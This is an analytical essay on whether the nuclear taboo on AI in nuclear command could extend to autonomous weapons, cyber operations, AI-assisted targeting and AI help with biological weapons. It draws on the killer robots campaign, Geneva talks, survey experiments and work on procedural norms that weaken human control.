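A taboo on other uses of AI would have few of the advantages that the nuclear taboo has. A nuclear explosion is hard to hide or mistake for anything else, so other governments would soon know if a state had used a nuclear weapon. Only nine states could use one. Survivors and photographs from Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed the public what the weapons do to people, and an organised movement kept the subject in politics.

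| Use | Visible line | Few possessors | Remembered horror | Organised movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, an explosion | Yes, nine states | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | No, autonomy can be a software setting | No | None comparable | Yes, since 2013 |
| Cyber operations | No, attackers usually hide | No | None comparable | Weak |
| AI-assisted conventional targeting | No, the bomb looks the same | No | Gaza, though the role of AI is in dispute | Partly, through the campaign on autonomous weapons |
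| AI help with biological weapons | Clear for the weapon, unclear for the help | Only at the frontier, where few companies build the best models | Epidemics more than attacks | Scientists, and a treaty already in force |

The table is a rough guide, because its list of advantages comes from one successful case. A norm can arise without some of these advantages. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 although lasers had not blinded thousands of soldiers in any war, and many states owned chemical weapons when the norm against using them took hold.

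Cyber operations look like the least promising case. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) point out in *Too brutal for war* that the vast majority of them have no physical effects, and it is hard to build a movement around harm that nobody can see. There are exceptions, such as the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which left more than 230,000 people without electricity in freezing weather. A narrow rule against interfering with nuclear command systems would probably have better prospects than a general one, because it could draw on the fear of accidental nuclear war and each nuclear-armed state would benefit if its rivals complied.

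AI-assisted targeting poses a different problem because the weapon is an ordinary bomb, and a survivor can't tell whether a program or an analyst chose the building. The public learned of Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, only because insiders talked to a journalist, and the army disputed their account. Critics who object to the number of civilian deaths can appeal to the rule against killing civilians without mentioning AI.

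AI help with biological weapons is the best candidate for grafting a new norm onto an existing one, because the weapons are already prohibited and the public already believes that spreading a deadly disease is wrong. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop such weapons or to help other states make them. The taboo would have to extend to a new actor, the AI company, and a new activity, giving advice. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask a model the same question about a virus, so a company that fully shares the taboo may still not know which questions to refuse.

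### The models that the autonomous weapons campaign borrowed

The best evidence on norm transfer comes from autonomous weapons, because a large campaign has tried it there. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched publicly in 2013 and had 160 member groups in 66 countries by May 2020. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compare the campaign's strategy with those of the earlier campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, and conclude that it borrowed too much from both.

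The landmine campaigners had to change how people saw a familiar weapon that armies considered legal, useful and defensive. Aid groups collected data from field hospitals, photographers showed the victims, and studies questioned whether mines affected the outcome of wars. When talks at the United Nations produced only a weak compromise, Canada led a separate process that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. China, India and Russia stayed away, but 14 months of negotiations led to a treaty in December 1997. Even some states outside the treaty have since changed their behaviour.

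The campaign against blinding lasers was quieter. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to persuade governments. The weapon was new, but everyone could imagine going blind. The United States first opposed a ban, then led support for one. It also got a narrower rule than France and Germany wanted, covering only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs.

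Both campaigns had a simple message about a particular injury, but autonomy doesn't cause one. It is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and a weapon may use it for one task but not another. A fully autonomous drone can look identical to a remotely piloted one. Rosert and Sauer, citing Tannenwald's work on the nuclear taboo, say this matters because stigma depends on a bright line between what is acceptable and what isn't.

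It is less clear which weapons count as autonomous than which count as nuclear. The Israeli weapon Harpy, for example, circles over an area, detects a radar and dives into it. Rosert and Sauer count it as fully autonomous because it selects and attacks its target without human intervention. Solovyeva and Hynek leave it out of their definition because it follows a script that people wrote in advance and attacks radars, not people.

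The campaign also borrowed the legal argument that had worked against landmines, that the weapon can't tell civilians from soldiers. But software, unlike a landmine, might eventually be able to do this, so Rosert and Sauer recommend arguing that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also recommend calling for a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, rather than for a ban on a type of weapon.

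Their advice avoids the problem of defining a category, and an argument from dignity will not become obsolete when the technology improves. But that argument also takes the campaign further from the nuclear taboo. A president who orders a nuclear strike on a city does not consider its inhabitants as individuals, so a human decision does little for their dignity. The case for human control of nuclear weapons depends much more on the danger of a mistake than on dignity.

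### Too many comparisons

The campaign's supporters also linked their cause to several other fears. In statements by activists, scientists, officials and journalists, Solovyeva and Hynek found comparisons with blinding lasers, weapons of mass destruction, biased algorithms and an uprising of intelligent machines. An open letter signed by 90 health professionals warned that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. News organisations illustrated their articles with pictures from the *Terminator* films, although the campaign had said from the start that this was not what it meant. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supports a ban, said he had tried to talk journalists out of using the image and "failed miserably".

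Solovyeva and Hynek argue that the comparisons backfired because they made the threat vague and easy to ridicule. In 2020 Ford, then an American arms control official, complained that campaigners had built their message around the murderous computer network in those films. He asked "who wouldn't be opposed to" killer robots if that was what campaigners meant by the term.

They also blame what they call hybridisation, in which experts, activists, companies and governments all become advocates and describe the problem to the public differently. Some supporters said that autonomous weapons did not exist yet, while others said they were already here. Some definitions covered only weapons that attack people, while others were broad enough to include a system that only shoots down missiles. Opponents used the confusion. Russia told the Geneva talks in 2017 that the lack of working examples was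 the main problem, and China said in 2018 that there was no clear, agreed definition.

This is good evidence that the message was inconsistent and that governments exploited the inconsistency, but not that a consistent message would have produced a treaty. Solovyeva and Hynek selected texts to illustrate their argument and had no similar campaign without the *Terminator* pictures for comparison. The landmine movement succeeded with more than a thousand member organisations, so having many voices can't be enough on its own to make a campaign fail. They reply that having many voices does harm when the weapon is complex and already familiar from science fiction. That is plausible, but they have almost no case besides autonomous weapons to support it.

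Military interest is a simpler explanation. Several of the strongest military powers are developing autonomous weapons, expect an advantage from them and have little reason to accept a ban, however it is worded. Rosert and Sauer answer that campaigns have won treaties against the wishes of major powers before, as with landmines. But the countries that joined the landmine treaty gave up a weapon of limited value. If autonomous weapons prove decisive in battle, a treaty without the main military powers might resemble the 2021 ban on nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

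### The talks up to late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one state can block a result. In 2020 only 30 of the treaty's members supported a ban on autonomous weapons, and Rosert and Sauer found no "champion state" to lead the push for one, as Canada had done with landmines.

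Support has since grown a great deal. By 2025, campaigners counted more than 120 governments in favour of negotiating a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The following November, its disarmament committee approved another by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against. The group of experts in Geneva has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Its mandate required it to finish in time for the existing treaty's review conference in November 2026, where the consensus rule would still apply. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by the end of that year.

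Most governments had taken a position on autonomous weapons before the General Assembly considered AI in nuclear command, which does not fit the idea that the nuclear rule comes first and others follow. The resolution on nuclear command also received 118 votes, far fewer than either resolution on autonomous weapons. This was partly because it made demands of nine particular states, whose allies were reluctant to offend them, while the resolutions on autonomous weapons mainly asked for more talks. If anything transferred, it may have been the phrase "human control", which would have moved from conventional weapons to nuclear ones.

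Rosert and Sauer recommended staying in Geneva and challenging the consensus rule, which the treaty doesn't strictly require. They rejected the alternative of negotiating elsewhere. The growth in support since 2020 strengthens the case for that alternative, but it doesn't solve the problem of who would join.

### Which weapons the public rejects

If a stigma can pass from one weapon to another, people should react similarly to weapons they put in the same class. Allison and colleagues tested American attitudes to six kinds of weapon in a January 2023 survey of 1,046 people, recruited through a paid online panel. Respondents read that Japan was in conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States was considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian arms factory. Each respondent rated 20 possible strikes, presented in pairs, and chose one from each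 pair. The researchers randomly varied the target country, the weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths so they could separate the effect of each.

| Change in the strike | Effect on approval, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional | +0.06 (not statistically significant) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
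| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |

Nuclear weapons were the least popular in the survey, but most of the drop in approval came with the move from conventional to chemical weapons. The public seems to treat weapons of mass destruction as a class. Diplomats grouped them together in 1948, and the shared label may have spread the stigma, but the survey can't confirm this because each kind of weapon is also horrifying in its own right.

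Allison and colleagues describe casualties as the strongest influence on support, and 71% of respondents rated them very important, compared with 58% for the type of weapon. But approval fell more when a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon replaced a conventional one than when deaths rose from "some" to "a massive amount". People may react to the name of a weapon more than they realise. Fear of retaliation doesn't explain the ranking, since respondents thought China about equally likely to hit back after a conventional attack (87.1%) and a chemical one (87.6%).

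The number of deaths also made less difference when the weapon was nuclear. Raising the number to "a massive amount" lowered approval of a conventional strike by 0.72 points and of a nuclear strike by only 0.30. This suggests an objection to the weapon itself, as Tannenwald's definition requires, although approval of nuclear strikes was already near the bottom of the scale and had less room to fall.

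The ranking is not fixed. Allison and colleagues note that a 2023 study led by Michal Smetana found more aversion to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, perhaps because Americans associate gas with "rogue" states. Other researchers have found that some people who profess a taboo on chemical weapons are insincere. The sample was also not random, and respondents first read a short description of each weapon, which may have influenced them.

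Cluster munitions are the most useful comparison for AI. More than half the world's countries have banned these weapons, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, but the United States has not. Fewer than a third of the respondents strongly supported a ban on them, compared with more than two-thirds for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A treaty can therefore exist for years without creating much stigma, at least in a country that has not joined it. If governments banned autonomous weapons by treaty, they should not assume that the ban would also lead people to see the weapons as immoral.

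Allison and colleagues did not include autonomous weapons in their study. They suggest that precise weapons may seem more usable, which would work against a taboo on them. Other polls look more encouraging for campaigners. In a December 2018 survey, 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed killer robots, though they did not have to weigh anything against their objection. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) cites early research suggesting that support depends on whether the weapons would protect a country's own troops or match a foreign rival's. Similarly, Americans asked about a nuclear strike on Iran were more willing to accept it when it would save American soldiers.

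### Nuclear command as a red line

The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists nuclear command among many other dangers. More than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, backed the appeal when the journalist Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it.

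The organisers give examples of red lines separately from the appeal, which doesn't specify any. One is a ban on handing nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to AI. Others concern autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, uncontrolled cyber attacks, help with weapons of mass destruction and systems that copy themselves. The organisers point out that the United States and China have already agreed on the nuclear principle. That agreement serves as a precedent, because two rivals that can accept one limit on AI might accept others.

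The 2024 statement by the United States and China is a narrow precedent for other uses of AI, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both leaders may also have given up little by agreeing to it, whereas governments and companies want cyber tools and surveillance. The agreement shows that the two countries can publish the same sentence about AI, but it is little evidence of whether they would give up something valuable.

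Putting the examples together is also a form of grafting, because a rule against self-copying software looks more serious beside a rule about nuclear launch. The history of the killer robots campaign suggests a risk that readers who find one item far-fetched will dismiss the others, including the one that two nuclear powers have endorsed. One can only guess whether this has happened to the red lines. The deadline was ambitious in any case, and the summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026 ended without a formal agreement on AI.

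### Whether a strict nuclear rule excuses looser ones

Success in the nuclear case could make it harder to restrict other uses of AI. If governments promise that a person will always decide on nuclear use, a weaker promise about drones may look reasonable by comparison. An official could argue that the dangerous decision is safe and that ordinary targeting needs only light supervision. This is a contrast effect, in which people judge something more favourably because they have just seen something worse.

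Tannenwald argued in 1999 that by setting nuclear weapons apart, the nuclear taboo can make very destructive conventional weapons seem acceptable. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed roughly as many people as the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, but it is much less prominent in public memory.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, the 2026 survey experiment on a war with Iran, offers some evidence that comparison can work this way. Once all respondents had both strikes to choose from, total support for nuclear use was 40% among those who had first seen only the larger strike and 32.2% among those who had first seen only the smaller one. Nobody appears to have tested the same effect on rules for AI. McGuire recalls that he and his colleagues looked for other decisions to reserve for humans and found no clear candidate. This could reflect either a contrast effect or a careful judgment on the merits.

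However, the strict rule on landmines made cluster munitions harder to defend, because people noticed the similarity. After the landmine treaty, campaigners described cluster munitions as "de facto landmines", and a separate treaty banned them in 2008. A nuclear rule could help campaigners in the same way if they persuaded the public that a machine's decision to kill is the same wrong whatever the weapon. It would be more likely to excuse looser rules for other weapons if officials presented nuclear weapons as a unique exception, as they usually do.

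Researchers could test fairly easily which effect is stronger. They could show half of a sample the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and then ask everyone how much human supervision an autonomous drone needs. If those who had read the statement asked for less supervision than the rest, that would be evidence of contrast, and if they asked for more, it would be evidence that the nuclear rule helps. Until someone runs this experiment, the danger that a strict nuclear rule will loosen the rules for other uses of AI is only a reasonable conjecture.

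### Norms that come from routine use

Influence may also run in the opposite direction, from everyday military practice to nuclear operations. Bode and Huelss argue that researchers pay too much attention to norms that governments debate in public, and that soldiers and engineers also create norms by developing, testing and using weapons. These procedural norms are shared ideas about the proper way to do a job, such as being efficient or protecting one's own troops, whereas fundamental norms concern what is morally right. Bode and Huelss worry that a procedure can become so normal that people regard it as right.

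Bode and Huelss's main example is the American use of armed drones against suspected terrorists. Many lawyers doubted that the strikes were legal, and no treaty specifically covered them. But the strikes spared American lives and seemed precise, and in a 2013 poll 75% of American voters approved of them. Bode and Huelss think the programme set a precedent that other states can exploit. The poll shows that a contested practice was popular, but it does not show that repetition made it popular, since voters might have approved from the start.

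The same process could change the meaning of human control. Bode and Huelss draw on the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who distinguishes five levels of supervision. At the highest level, a person considers a specific target before starting an attack. At a lower level, a person picks from a program's list of targets. Lower still, the program chooses the target and the person has a limited time to veto it. A government could describe any of these as human control. American policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without fixing a level, so commanders and engineers will help decide what is appropriate in practice. They will be under pressure to accept less supervision, because waiting for a person slows the system down.

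This would affect nuclear operations only if officers first got used to brief approvals in conventional war. They, or the officials who write the rules, would then have to start seeing a brief approval as adequate control and apply that standard to nuclear warnings and options.

Some evidence supports the first step in this chain. Israeli officers described approving targets in about 20 seconds, although other researchers doubt those reports. The pledges on nuclear weapons use the same undefined words as the debate on conventional weapons, so their wording would not prevent their meaning from weakening. The Pentagon's plan to connect conventional and nuclear command systems would bring habits in the two areas closer together. The last step is conjecture. Bode and Huelss make no claim about nuclear command, and their article proposes a way to study norms but does not measure a change in one.

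They also mention that military culture can slow the adoption of AI. Armed forces depend on control, and the US military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them, partly because of a "cultural disinclination" to let software decide on attacks. This culture is especially strong among nuclear crews, whose locked safes and two-officer rules developed independently of drone warfare. But those rules govern how an order is carried out. AI is more likely to reach the analysts and advisers who shape what the president hears, since many of them also work on conventional wars and may bring their usual tools with them.

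Records from exercises could show whether habits are spreading. Investigators could measure how long officers spend on a machine-generated warning, how often they open the original sensor data, and whether officers who transferred from units that use AI heavily open it less often. A steady fall in checking while the written rules stayed the same would be the clearest sign of a norm changing through practice.

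The two dangers call for different precautions. A separate, stricter definition of human control for nuclear operations would protect that control from habits formed elsewhere, but it would also encourage officials to treat nuclear weapons as the exception and be less careful with other weapons. A single definition for all weapons would avoid this, but a standard that commanders can meet hundreds of times a day would be far too weak for responding to a nuclear warning. There is little direct evidence for either danger, so the choice should probably depend on which mistake would do more harm, and that favours a separate nuclear definition.
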